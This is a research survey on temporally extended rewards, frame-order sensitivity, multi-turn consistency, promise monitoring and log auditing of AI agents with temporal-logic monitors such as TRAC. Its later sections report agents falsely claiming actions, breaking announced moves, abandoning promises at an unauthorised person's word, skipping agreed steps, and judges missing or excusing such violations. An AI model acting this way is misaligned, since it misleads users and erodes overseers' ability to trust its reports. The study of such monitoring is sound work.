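The two projects' success rates aren't comparable because SOLE-R1's task is harder. SOLE-R1 judges camera images throughout training and needs no successful runs of the new task. Video2STL needs such runs, and in the manipulation experiments it could use exact positions from the simulator. *Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that combines camera images with a separate memory. The method queries an image-and-text model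 once per run for a list of subgoals and a guess at which are already complete. A second model tracks the objects in the video, and a statistical filter uses their positions to update the probability that each subgoal is complete. The reward comes from changes in these probabilities. On four simulated tasks, robots trained this way completed about as many subgoals as robots trained on the simulator's own rewards.

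*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead scores the whole video at once. It turns the video of each failed run into a single vector and gives a higher reward the closer that vector is to those of successful runs. A policy that began with a 48.9% success rate on a standard set of tasks reached 99.2% after 200 training steps, though the simulator still had to report which runs succeeded. Such a score can reflect the order of events only if the network that produces the vector captures that order.

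### Why rewarding every frame can freeze a video

Models that generate video from text face the same problem, but their frames are the product itself. In *Video Generation Models*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) survey ways to improve these models after their initial training. They point out that small errors in single frames can accumulate over a video, and that reliable judgements of how a video develops over time are scarce and expensive. A model that judges still images is a cheap alternative.

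Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Forcing*, found that rewarding individual frames can reduce motion. Their generator makes a video in chunks, each continuing from the last. It first learned to imitate samples from a slower model, which taught it consistent motion, but its pictures lacked detail. They then trained it with ImageReward, a model that predicts which images people prefer for a given description. Rewarding only the last frame raised the total score on VBench, a standard set of video tests, from 68.77 to 84.92. When they rewarded randomly chosen frames instead, the degree of motion fell by more than ten percentage points.

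They explain that ImageReward judges how well a single image matches the text and focuses on fine visual detail. It has no information about how one frame leads to the next, so training on random frames favours attractive still pictures over coherent movement. Summing the frame scores can also discourage movement. If one pose of a running dog scores higher than all the others, a video that repeats this pose in every frame gets the highest possible total, and any movement away from it lowers the score.

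Rewarding the last frame doesn't reward motion either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it preserves motion better because the last frame comes at the end of the generation process, so the generator can keep most of the movement it learned in the first stage.

A video can also have good motion but show events in the wrong order. In *TempAct*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a dog that should sit, then pick up a ball and run, but in the generated video it was already holding the ball while it sat. Each frame of such a video may look reasonable, and they note that CLIP and ImageReward scores often don't respond to the order of events.

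One video-generation system used a language model to split each request into steps, a generator to carry them out, and a video-language model to score the results. Training both the planner and the generator raised the average score for following the requested order from 0.400 to 0.462, on a scale from 0 to 1. This average combines scores from two judges, one of which was not used in training. The judges agreed with human comparisons of the same pairs of videos 76% and 81% of the time.

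A reward for the full video helped the planner but harmed the generator. According to one judge, the score was 0.340 when the generator wasn't trained, 0.313 when it was trained on the full-video reward, and 0.390 when it was rewarded for following each new step as the step began. Wang and colleagues conclude that the full-video reward is too coarse for such low-level changes. Each update affected only the first chunk after a new step began, but the full-video score also depended on everything that came later, so most of the variation in that score probably had nothing to do with the chunk being trained.

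### Checking a generated video against a formula

Temporal logic can check the order of events explicitly. In *We'll Fix it in Post*, Choi, Sharan and colleagues (2025) score generated videos with an existing method, NeuS-V, then edit the parts that fail. Their running example is a prompt about a person meditating beside a lake, who gets up after "a few seconds" and stands "for a moment" before walking off.

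A language model first turns the prompt into basic facts, such as "person is standing", and a formula that specifies their order. The formula for this prompt requires meditating by the lake, then standing, then walking away. It omits "a few seconds" and "for a moment", so a video with the wrong durations could still pass.

Next, an image-and-text model estimates the probability that each fact holds in each frame. The researchers calibrate these estimates against the model's accuracy, so that a confidence of 0.8 means it is right about 80% of the time. A program then builds a probabilistic automaton, whose states represent combinations of facts and whose transitions have probabilities. Each path through the automaton is one possible account of what the video shows. Finally, a model checker, which tests systems against formulas, calculates the probability that the video satisfies the formula.

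A simplified example with two frames shows why this score depends on order. Suppose the model assigns these confidences:

| Frame | Standing | Walking away |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The rule is that the person stands in the first frame and walks away in the second. If the detections are independent, a video that shows these events in order satisfies the rule with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A video that shows them in reverse satisfies it with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The average confidence is 0.5 in both cases, so averaging frame scores wouldn't distinguish the two videos. However, when probabilities are multiplied, detection errors accumulate as formulas get longer.

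To decide what to edit, the program treats each fact in turn as certain throughout the video, recalculates the probability, and picks the fact that raises it most. Suppose the person never leaves, so the confidence for "walking away" in frame B is only 0.1. The probability is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Making "standing" certain raises it to only 0.1, but making "walking away" certain raises it to 0.9, so the program picks "walking away". A similar frame-by-frame calculation finds the moment where the missing fact would help most. The program cuts the video there, a language model writes a prompt for the continuation, and the video generator makes a new ending. The program repeats this process until the score passes 0.7 or it has made as many attempts as there are facts.

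The table gives the average scores for three video generators.

| Generator | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Gen-3 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Pika 2.2 | 0.577 | 0.811 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.499 | 0.628 |

Pika's score rose more on the hardest prompts, whose formulas have three temporal operators, going from 0.373 to 0.729. Generating Pika's videos one step at a time, without the diagnosis, raised its overall average only to 0.612. The edits slightly reduced general video quality, from 0.789 to 0.772 on VBench.

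These scores probably overstate the improvement, because the same method finds the faults, determines when to stop and measures the result. If a program keeps making new versions until one scores above 0.7, some will pass because the detector made a mistake. Choi, Sharan and colleagues reply that they use the score to locate faults and don't optimise it directly, but the stopping rule still selects for high scores. Better evidence comes from a separate benchmark, where Pika's average rose from 0.394 to 0.505, and from blind comparisons by people. They preferred the edited version in 52% of comparisons and the original in only a few, and the rest were ties.

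The detector looks at single frames, so it can recognise an open door but can't tell whether somebody is opening or closing a half-open one. The formula has to express such an event as a change between facts visible in still images, such as "door closed" followed by "door open".

### Do models use the order of the frames?

A simpler remedy would be to give a video-language model many frames and ask whether events happened in the right order. This works only if the model uses the order of the frames, which researchers can test by shuffling them.

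In 2025, shuffling a video's frames often made surprisingly little difference to models' scores. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) reports that scores held up for several kinds of model, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. *What Happens When* (2025) found that two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of their accuracy across nine benchmarks. This doesn't prove that the models ignore order, because some questions may not depend on it. For example, any frame that shows the pan may be enough to tell what someone is cooking.

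One way to separate the two explanations is to test other models on the same videos. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) did this with videos of facial expressions. Shuffling the frames changed the score of Qwen3-VL, an openly available model, from 0.5511 to 0.5538, while the scores of specialised video models fell sharply. The order therefore seems to contain useful information that Qwen3-VL didn't use. However, the specialised models may have done badly because they hadn't been trained on shuffled videos.

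Results are more mixed for events that are easy to miss. *Moment-Video* (2026) tested three models with questions about very brief events. Shuffling the frames lowered their accuracy by 7.9, 2.4 and 5.2 percentage points, so order mattered somewhat. But the models relied more on seeing the event than on the order of the frames. On a subset of the questions, removing the frames that showed the key event lowered accuracy by 15.0, 7.7 and 10.7 points.

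Ordinary training can improve a model's answers without teaching it to use the order of the frames. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) describes training models on video questions with checkable answers. On one set of 105 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B got 37.1% right with the frames in order and 40.0% with them shuffled. After the most effective training, it got 46.7% right in order and 48.6% shuffled. Across all the tests, 38 of 41 confidence intervals for the advantage of the true order included zero. Many of these intervals were wide, so small advantages could exist, but the higher accuracy isn't evidence that the model learned to follow events over time.

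Training aimed at frame order works better. *ORDO* (2026) describes models trained on questions whose answers depend on the sequence of frames. Shuffling or reversing the frames of a motion test lowered the original models' scores by about 9 points and the trained models' scores by 24 to 30. On the altered videos, the trained models scored within 2.3 points of the original models, so nearly all of their advantage came from using frame order.

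The same work suggests that the original models had some of the necessary information but didn't use it. When the question was whether an object was speeding up or slowing down, a simple classifier reading Qwen3.5-9B's internal activations was right 83% of the time at an early layer but only 60% at the final layer. The model's own answers were right 52% of the time, no better than guessing.

*From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge via Self-Generated Comparisons* (2026) applies this kind of training to models that judge claims about the order of events. The trained judges performed closer to chance when the frames were shuffled and below chance when they were reversed, as one would expect if they relied on frame order. Anyone choosing a video model as a judge can try the same test on a few recorded runs. A model that gives a run and its reverse the same score can't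 enforce a rule about which event came first.

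## Conversations: staying consistent and keeping promises

In a conversation, the snapshot is a single reply. Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot whether she can get a refund on a cheap ticket. It answers that the fare is non-refundable, but that she can change the date for £40. It then answers a question about luggage. Later she writes that she can't travel, and the chatbot replies sympathetically that she can cancel online and get her money back within five days. The first and last replies contradict each other, but a rater who sees one reply at a time could give all three top marks because each is polite, clear and relevant.

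A rater with a copy of the fare rules could catch the false reply without seeing the rest of the conversation. Often, though, raters have no such reference to check. If a chatbot playing a patient says in one reply that she has never seen a therapist, and in another that her last therapist was kind, neither reply is wrong by itself.

Developers commonly train chat models much as Christiano and colleagues trained their simulated robots, but the rater compares two possible replies to a prompt instead of two clips. If the prompt contains only the customer's latest question, the reward for the refund reply doesn't depend on what the chatbot said earlier, so training can't penalise the contradiction.

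Showing the rater the whole conversation so far partly fixes this, because the rater can then mark down a reply that contradicts an earlier one. But both candidate replies follow the same earlier turns, so if the chatbot's first answer was wrong, the rater can only choose between a reply that contradicts it and one that repeats the mistake. Nothing that happens later lowers the first answer's score.

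### Preferences between whole conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argued that raters often can't judge a reply until they see where it leads. A chatbot that asks for more details may look less helpful than one that answers at once, but the extra question may lead to a much better answer. Their method therefore compares two complete conversations that start from the same prompt. It looks for the policy

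π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′),

where P is the probability that the judge prefers a conversation produced by π to one produced by π′. Any policy beats itself half the time, so the best policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any rival. During training, the current policy produces two conversations and a preference model estimates which is better. A second network estimates from a partial conversation how likely the finished one is to win, which lets the algorithm give early replies credit or blame for what happens later.

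They tested this on a simulated teacher who had to explain a topic to a simulated student without knowing how the student liked to learn. The judge preferred the best version of the new method to single-reply training in 95% of comparisons with a teacher model of 3 billion parameters, and in 72% with a smaller teacher. The single-reply training already used a judge instructed to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation.

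The same language model that had labelled the training data also judged these comparisons, and nobody counted contradictions. A judgement of a whole conversation can penalise a contradiction, but it mixes consistency with everything else that makes a conversation good. It also doesn't identify which reply was at fault, so the learner has to infer that.

### Keeping a simulated person in character

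Another option is to measure consistency directly. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, did this for language models that simulate people. Developers use such models as patients or students when they train and test other systems, but the models often fall out of character. A simulated patient with depression may recover after a few replies, and in earlier work a tutor could easily persuade a simulated student to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach.

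Their measures rely on a language-model judge, J(x, y), which returns 1 if text y is consistent with text x and 0 otherwise. Let P be the persona description and r₁, …, r_T the lines the model produces.

- *Prompt-to-line consistency* compares each line with the persona. It is the average of J(P, rₜ) over all T lines.
- *Line-to-line consistency* compares each line with the same speaker's earlier lines. It is the average, from the second line on, of the smallest J(rᵢ, rₜ) for any earlier line i, so a single conflict is enough to fail a line.
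- *Q&A consistency* compares answers with the persona. The judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the persona, the model answers them at each point in the conversation, and the score is the share of answers that match.

The first two measures compare only two texts at a time. Any two of the lines "I'm an only child", "I've never married" and "My niece is visiting" are compatible, because an only child can have a niece by marriage and an unmarried person can have one through a sibling. All three together are contradictory, but the line-to-line formula gives them a perfect score. In practice the judge reads the whole history at once and might detect the contradiction, although its instructions cover only conflicts with individual lines. Q&A consistency uses the whole conversation, but the model can see its persona while it answers, so it may answer correctly even after its lines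 have drifted.

The first measure can miss lines that build on an earlier contradiction, as one of the published conversations shows. The model plays Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability at a brewery. In his first line he says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue, and in his second he describes a cliff rescue. The judge failed both lines but passed the next three, in which he keeps talking about the same invented employer. It saw each line in isolation, and a remark about wilderness education suits an environmentalist.

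Line-to-line consistency has a different weakness. Ethan's later lines would pass because they agree with his false first line. If he then correctly said that he came from Wisconsin, that line would fail. Abdulhai and colleagues found that as conversations got longer, two of their three models drifted from their personas while their line-to-line scores rose. They suspect that the lines that didn't fit the personas were consistent with each other.

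They used prompt-to-line consistency for training. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to imitate the collected conversations, and then trained it with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each action was a whole reply, and the model's input was the conversation so far. The table gives the average prompt-to-line scores.

| Task | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
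|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Student with a set learning style | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| Patient in therapy | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 |

The share of inconsistent lines fell by 95%, 97% and 72%. The paper's summary gives a reduction of "over 55%", which seems to refer to the 58.5% rise in the first task's score. In open-ended chat, imitation alone produced nearly all of the improvement. In the therapy task, the trained model still scored 0.877 in 60-line conversations, compared with 0.571 before training.

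The training was multi-turn, but the reward for each line depended only on that line and the persona. This can work because the persona is written in advance and never changes, so it serves the same purpose as the "approved" flag. The persona doesn't cover facts a character makes up during the conversation, such as a sister's name. The reported scores after training use the same measure the model trained on, so they don't show whether the model also contradicted itself less.

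To check the judge, the researchers had about thirty people rate lines from 1 to 6 and counted ratings of 4 or more as consistent. In their tables, the judge agreed with people 80% of the time, and people agreed with each other 73% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55 between the judge and people and 0.30 among people. The figures in the paper's text are lower, including a kappa of only 0.06 among people. Either way, people often disagreed about what counts as consistent. The researchers cite agreement with people as a reason for choosing prompt-to-line consistency, but in their tables the judge agreed with people more often on line-to-line consistency (91%) than on prompt-to-line consistency (84%).

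The judge also made some odd decisions. One patient was supposed to have severe imposter syndrome and attribute all his successes to luck. When he said he felt he was "on borrowed time", the judge marked the line as inconsistent with his background.

### Changing an answer for good reason

People change their minds, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise simulated people for doing so. This matters most for the simulated patient, because one that stays depressed whatever the therapist does can't be used to tell good therapy from bad.

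The airline has the same problem. The consistency rule from the start of this report, □(said_nonrefundable → □¬said_refundable), forbids the chatbot from ever correcting itself. If its first answer was wrong, a chatbot trained on this rule should stick to the error. A better rule allows for corrections:

□(said_nonrefundable → (¬said_refundable W corrected))

Here *corrected* is true at a step where the chatbot has new evidence, such as the result of looking up the fare, and tells the customer that its earlier answer was wrong. Both conditions are necessary. If the labeller accepts any apology as a correction, the chatbot can keep contradicting itself as long as it apologises each time. A customer merely repeating her demand is not new evidence.

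### The life of a promise

An agent breaks a promise by what it does or fails to do, so comparing its statements won't reveal the breach. Researchers studying multi-agent systems (several interacting programs) developed a notation for promises long before today's language models. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) gives a common form, C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The debtor owes the creditor the consequent once the antecedent holds. For example, an agent might owe Alice a report once a data export finishes.

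The commitment then moves through a life cycle. Names vary, but the main states are these:

| State | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Created | The agent has made the promise, but the export hasn't finished |
| Active (or "detached") | The export has finished, so the agent now owes the report |
| Discharged | The agent has sent the report |
| Violated | The deadline has passed without a report |
| Cancelled | The agent has withdrawn the promise, as the agreed terms allow |
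| Released | Alice has let the agent off |

*Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (2011) points out that a program can track these states without knowing what the agent intends. The program does need reliable evidence of what the agent did. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a commitment counts as discharged only after the party who delegated the task has verified the evidence, and weak evidence alone doesn't prove a violation.

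Suppose the agent promises to send the report within three steps of the export finishing. As a formula:

□(promise → ((finished → ◇≤3 (send ∨ release)) W release))

The operator ◇≤3 means "now or within the next three steps". The formula requires that, after the promise and until Alice releases the agent, if the export finishes, a report or a release must follow within three steps. This assumes that the export finishes only once. Because the promise has a deadline, a monitor can detect a violation. Here the monitor follows one kept promise and one broken one.

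| Step | Kept: event | Kept: monitor | Broken: event | Broken: monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | promise | created | promise | created |
| 2 | nothing | created | nothing | created |
| 3 | export finishes | active, 3 steps left | export finishes | active, 3 steps left |
| 4 | nothing | active, 2 left | nothing | active, 2 left |
| 5 | report sent | discharged | agent writes "It's on its way" | active, 1 left |
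| 6 | nothing | discharged | nothing | violated |

The message at step 5 of the broken run might please a rater, but it doesn't change the monitor's state. If Alice had written "Don't bother" at step 4, the monitor would have moved to *released*, and the agent's silence at step 6 would have been fine. An agent that never promises anything also satisfies the formula.

Each promise needs its own copy of the monitor. In an example from *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019), an exchange about jam must not discharge a commitment about figs.

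An agent can make a promise that it has no way to keep. For example, a chatbot may say "I'll remind you tomorrow" when it cannot run again until the user writes. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on requests that could prompt such promises. Without tools or information about their own limits, the models made an impossible promise or falsely claimed to have acted in 45.9% of replies. A frontier model did so in 4.4%. An evaluator can detect this failure from one reply and a list of the agent's tools.

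### Who can release an agent from its promise

The monitor above relies on the label *release*, which depends on who is speaking. In Munindar Singh's 1999 theory, only the creditor or the rules governing the commitment can release the debtor. A manager who outranks Alice can't release someone from a promise made to her unless those rules allow it.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether language models keep a promise until someone with the right to cancel it does so. In a simulated office chat, an agent promised a colleague to do something once a condition was met, such as booking a room when the agenda was final. Later, somebody cancelled the request. The researchers varied who cancelled it and how, and counted two errors: carrying out a promise after a valid cancellation, and dropping one when the person cancelling had no right to do so.

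Smaller models tended to act on a promise even after the creditor had cancelled it. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 69% of runs where the creditor cancelled directly, typically acknowledging the cancellation and then booking the room anyway a few turns later. Larger models tended to drop a promise when an unauthorised colleague told them to. Without a policy on who may cancel, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. Models also sometimes dropped promises that nobody had cancelled, in 8% to 64% of runs without the policy, so a simple count of unkept promises would mix forgetting with obeying the wrong person.

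Reminding the models whom they owed the promise to reduced unauthorised releases but made three models more likely to act after a valid release. The reminder still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. Wei and colleagues then let five models keep their own ledger of promises and their status. The ledger almost eliminated the first error in four of them. But without a policy, the models recorded invalid cancellations as releases in 42% to 85% of runs. With both the ledger and a one-paragraph policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone. The model needed a memory of each promise's state and a rule for when that state may change, which are the two parts of a monitor.

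Being told that a promise has become impossible to keep is different from being released from it. Anyone can report that the room is closed on Friday, but the agent should check the report before it gives up. Four of the six models did so in at most 35% of runs, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 65%.

### Do agents do what they announce?

Asking an agent whether it will follow its instructions reveals little. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), a judge rated the agents' stated commitment at 4 or 5 out of 5 in every run, but 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model, then broke the rules under pressure. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that agrees to open fifty files one at a time and then processes them all with one command. An evaluator can detect this shortcut from the log of tool calls but not from the reply alone.

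Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, measured the gap between words and actions in six games. Groups of five agents played ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, and then chose its actual move after seeing all the announcements. When all five agents used the same model, the share of announcements they broke depended heavily on the game:

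| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

In the games with the most broken announcements, the break was already in the private plan more than 90% of the time. The rate of broken announcements could also change quickly. In a game where diners split a restaurant bill, Claude broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second.

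These announcements were weaker than promises, because nobody had asked for them and breaking them carried no penalty. Breaking them also didn't always hurt the other players. In the restaurant game, the Llama agents kept saying they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which left the group better off than if they had all done as they said.

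## Auditing agent logs: language-model judges against a logic monitor

Checking whether an agent did what it announced means reading its logs, and an agent that works all day produces far more text than people can check. One option is to give a language model the log and the rules and ask which rules the agent broke. Alamdari and colleagues argue that language models do this badly when a rule connects events far apart in the log. In their method, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), a language model only supplies the labels, and a small program checks them against a rule written in LTL.

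TRAC is designed for companies that build products on someone else's model and can see only its inputs and outputs. Such a company may still be liable for what the model does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false statements by its chatbot.

### Rewriting the rule after each step

After every step, TRAC gives one of three verdicts. The verdict is *violated* if every possible continuation of the log breaks the rule, *satisfied* if every continuation meets it, and *undecided* otherwise. For the rule ¬delete W approve, the verdict stays undecided until the first step with a deletion or an approval. It then becomes satisfied if that step includes an approval, and violated if it doesn't.

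The program finds the verdict by progression, which replaces the rule with whatever the rest of the log still has to satisfy. Bacchus and colleagues' regression looked one step back, and progression looks one step ahead:

- A basic fact becomes "true" or "false", depending on the labels for the current step.
- ○p becomes p.
- □p becomes (p progressed through this step) ∧ □p.
- ◇p becomes (p progressed through this step) ∨ ◇p.
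- For "not", "and" and "or", the program progresses each part separately.

The log has satisfied the rule if the whole formula shrinks to "true", and violated it if the formula shrinks to "false". Here is the invoice rule, R = □(invoice → ◇pay), on a log of four steps.

| Step | Labels | invoice → ◇pay becomes | What remains after the step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | true | R | undecided |
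| 2 | invoice | ◇pay | ◇pay ∧ R | undecided |
| 3 | none | true | ◇pay ∧ R | undecided |
| 4 | pay | true | R | undecided |

At step 1 there is no invoice, so the condition holds trivially and only the original rule, R, remains. The invoice at step 2 adds an obligation, ◇pay, which the program carries forward past steps 2 and 3 because nobody pays at either step. The payment at step 4 turns ◇pay into "true", which leaves only R, ready for the next invoice.

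The verdict never changes because the rule is a response property with no deadline. The remaining formula is more informative because it shows, after steps 2 and 3, that a payment is outstanding.

An auditor who knows that the log is complete can count any unmet requirement as a failure. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) does this with a version of LTL for finite logs. In its system, ContrAgent, a rule with an unanswered trigger stays "active" during the session and becomes "fail" if the session ends without the required response. Each rule can also include an assumption about the agent's surroundings, for example that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. If the assumption fails, ContrAgent reports that separately rather than as a failure by the agent.

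ContrAgent compiles each rule into a finite-state machine, which is the more common approach. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because an auditor can add or remove a rule at any time without rebuilding anything, and because the remaining formula is readable. TRAC also saves the step, its labels and the new formula whenever the formula changes. This record, called a witness, lets a person trace a verdict to the few steps that produced it.

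### A guarantee that needs perfect labels

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound if the labeller reports every relevant fact and no false ones. In that case, if TRAC reports a violation, no continuation of the log can satisfy the rule, and if it reports that the rule is satisfied, no continuation can violate it.

TRAC is sound, but it doesn't always detect a violation as early as possible. For example, no log can satisfy the contradictory rule ◇pay ∧ □¬pay, "pay eventually and never pay", but progression returns the same formula at each step without a payment, so the verdict stays undecided. Alamdari and colleagues cite Bauer and Falcone's argument that such cases rarely occur in real specifications.

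Imperfect labels are a much bigger practical problem. Suppose the rule is "never drop anything", and the labeller wrongly reports a drop at 1% of steps. If these errors are independent, the chance of no false reports in 200 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A perfectly behaved agent therefore has about an 87% chance of being wrongly judged *violated*. The table gives this chance for other error rates and log lengths, under the same assumption.

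| False reports per step | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

Labelling errors can also hide violations. If the labeller mistakes a polite "thanks" for an approval at step 3, the rule ¬delete W approve is permanently satisfied, and TRAC will not flag any later unapproved deletion. If the labeller misses a real approval, TRAC will flag the next legitimate deletion as a violation.

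One remedy is to recheck the labels at the steps that led to a violation. If a second labeller also makes a false report 1% of the time, and its errors are independent of the first's, the combined rate falls to 0.01% and the risk over 200 steps falls to 2%. Asking the same model twice would probably help less, since it may repeat its mistake. Rechecking violations would not catch the false approval at step 3, because that error prevents any violation from appearing.

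Another remedy is to let the monitor return uncertain verdicts. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a monitor with four possible verdicts, designed so that an uncertain result from one component can't produce a definite refusal.

ContrAgent establishes its basic facts with fixed tests instead of language-model labels. The tests check things like whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or how many calls the agent has made. The same log therefore always gets the same verdict, but such tests suit tool calls better than conversation. For instance, one of Alamdari and colleagues' example rules requires an agent to greet each customer warmly, and it would be hard to write a text pattern for that.

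### Restarting the monitor

In the basic version of TRAC, a verdict of *violated* is permanent, so one false label at step 10 makes the remaining 190 steps useless for checking that rule. Alamdari and colleagues' second version restores the original formula after each definite verdict and continues monitoring, so an auditor can count violations rather than only learn that at least one occurred.

Restarting doesn't prevent false alarms. With a 1% error rate, an agent that never drops anything will set off about two alarms in 200 steps. An agent that drops something 20 times will set off about 22, so the auditor can tell careful agents from careless ones by counting alarms. When a single violation matters, such as the deletion of a customer database, counting doesn't help, and somebody has to examine the witness for each alarm.

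A restart also erases the monitor's record of earlier events. Suppose an agent may email a customer at most once, but sends three emails. The monitor reports the second email and restarts, so it treats the third as the first. If invoices must be paid within 30 days, one late payment would trigger a restart that also erases the record of any other invoice still awaiting payment.

Restarting after a *satisfied* verdict, as the published algorithm does, can create false violations. An approval satisfies ¬delete W approve, so the monitor restores the formula. If the agent then deletes the file, the monitor reports a violation because there has been no approval since the restart, even though the agent had approval before deleting. The designer can prevent this by using a label that stays true once somebody has approved, like the "approved" flag, or by restarting only after violations.

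### Three audits

Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with language-model judges in three simulated environments. They had several language models act as agents, told them the rules, and recorded their actions.

- In *IPC-Trucks*, an agent plans how one truck should deliver 20 packages. It has 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1 and loading certain packages at most once.
- In *TextWorld*, a text game, an agent cooks a meal. It has four rules. For example, it must examine anything it picks up in the next step, and may take the knife only if it cuts something within four steps.
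- In *ScienceWorld*, another text game, an agent measures temperatures. It has five rules, one of which is to measure a substance before putting it in a box.

They compared three kinds of judge with the restarting version of TRAC, which used labels supplied by a language model. The first judge read the log and the rules in plain English. The second also received examples of compliance and violation for each rule. The third received all this and a correct list of the facts that held at every step, and was told to treat the list as true.

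They scored each method with F1, which combines precision (the share of its reports that were right) and recall (the share of the real cases it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A method that finds 8 of 10 violations and raises 8 false alarms has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of about 0.62.

TRAC had the highest F1 in all three environments, averaged over 40 runs. TRAC with small labelling models did better than the largest models acting as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs far more to run. Giving the judges the correct facts did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they failed at connecting events over time and not just at recognising them.

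The comparison favoured TRAC in some ways, though. The answer key came from running the same restarting monitor on perfect labels, which a program read from the simulator. If a formula didn't quite match its English version, or a restart erased something relevant, TRAC and the answer key would share the error, and a judge that followed the English rule would be marked wrong. In the email example, the answer key would count a judge's report of the third email as a mistake, even though the report would be correct by any ordinary reading of the rule.

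The judge also had a harder task than the labeller. The labeller answered narrow questions about one step, while the judge had to check every rule against the whole log and output a verdict for each action. A judge that checked one rule at a time might have done better. Every rule in the three audits was a safety property, so the audits did not test an open-ended rule like the one about invoices.

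Five of the six labelling models were right 98–99% of the time in both text games. The smallest, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, matched that in ScienceWorld but reached only 87% in TextWorld. In IPC-Trucks, all six scored between 77% and 79%. Size probably didn't limit them there, since a small model did as well as one of the largest. The prompt asked whether a given action satisfied a given fact, but whether a space in the truck is free depends on what the agent loaded earlier. The labellers may therefore have lacked the necessary history, in which case a program that tracks the truck's contents would help more than a better model.

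### How distance and number affect a judge

To test reasoning about time on its own, Alamdari and colleagues also generated artificial logs whose facts were impossible to misread. Each step mentioned a random animal, shape, colour and number, such as a deer, a red oval and the number 19. The models had to decide whether a complete log satisfied a rule. Half of the logs did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

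The simple rule was ◇(A ∧ ○◇B), meaning that A happens at some point and B happens later. The complex rule was a branching tree, in which one event must lead to either of two others, each of these to either of two more, and so on, along any of 16 paths to the same final event. They varied three things:

- *Distance.* The gap between the relevant events ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. With the simple rule, smaller models began to get worse at a gap of about 10 and fell almost to chance, while the strongest models stayed accurate. With the complex rule, the strongest models also got worse as the gap grew.
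- *Number of rules.* The models judged between 1 and 20 rules at once. Accuracy fell as the number rose, and the strongest models were clearly affected only with complex rules.
- *Facts per step.* Each step described several numbered entities, of which the rule mentioned only some. Again, smaller models got worse even with the simple rule, and the strongest only with the complex one.

The logs grew longer as the gap widened, so the first test doesn't separate the effect of distance from the effect of length. Rewording the rules more precisely or adding the LTL formula did not reliably help. Alamdari and colleagues didn't run TRAC on these logs because it makes no mistakes when the labels are correct.

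The experiments used GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 or 2025. Today's models are much stronger, so the point at which accuracy starts to fall has probably moved, perhaps a long way. The tested models also had no tools. A model that can write and run code could check whether A comes before B with a few lines of Python, however far apart they are.

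### Newer judges and judges that write code

Tests of somewhat newer models show a similar pattern. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, compared the verdicts of Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 200 samples with the majority label from three people. The models agreed well with people about whether an agent had read files properly, damaged its environment or used too many resources, but had trouble judging whether it had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action across a long log. Gemini 3 Flash, the most reliable of the three, was also the judge that missed many of the safety violations in *Claw-Eval* and sometimes excused the agent's behaviour.

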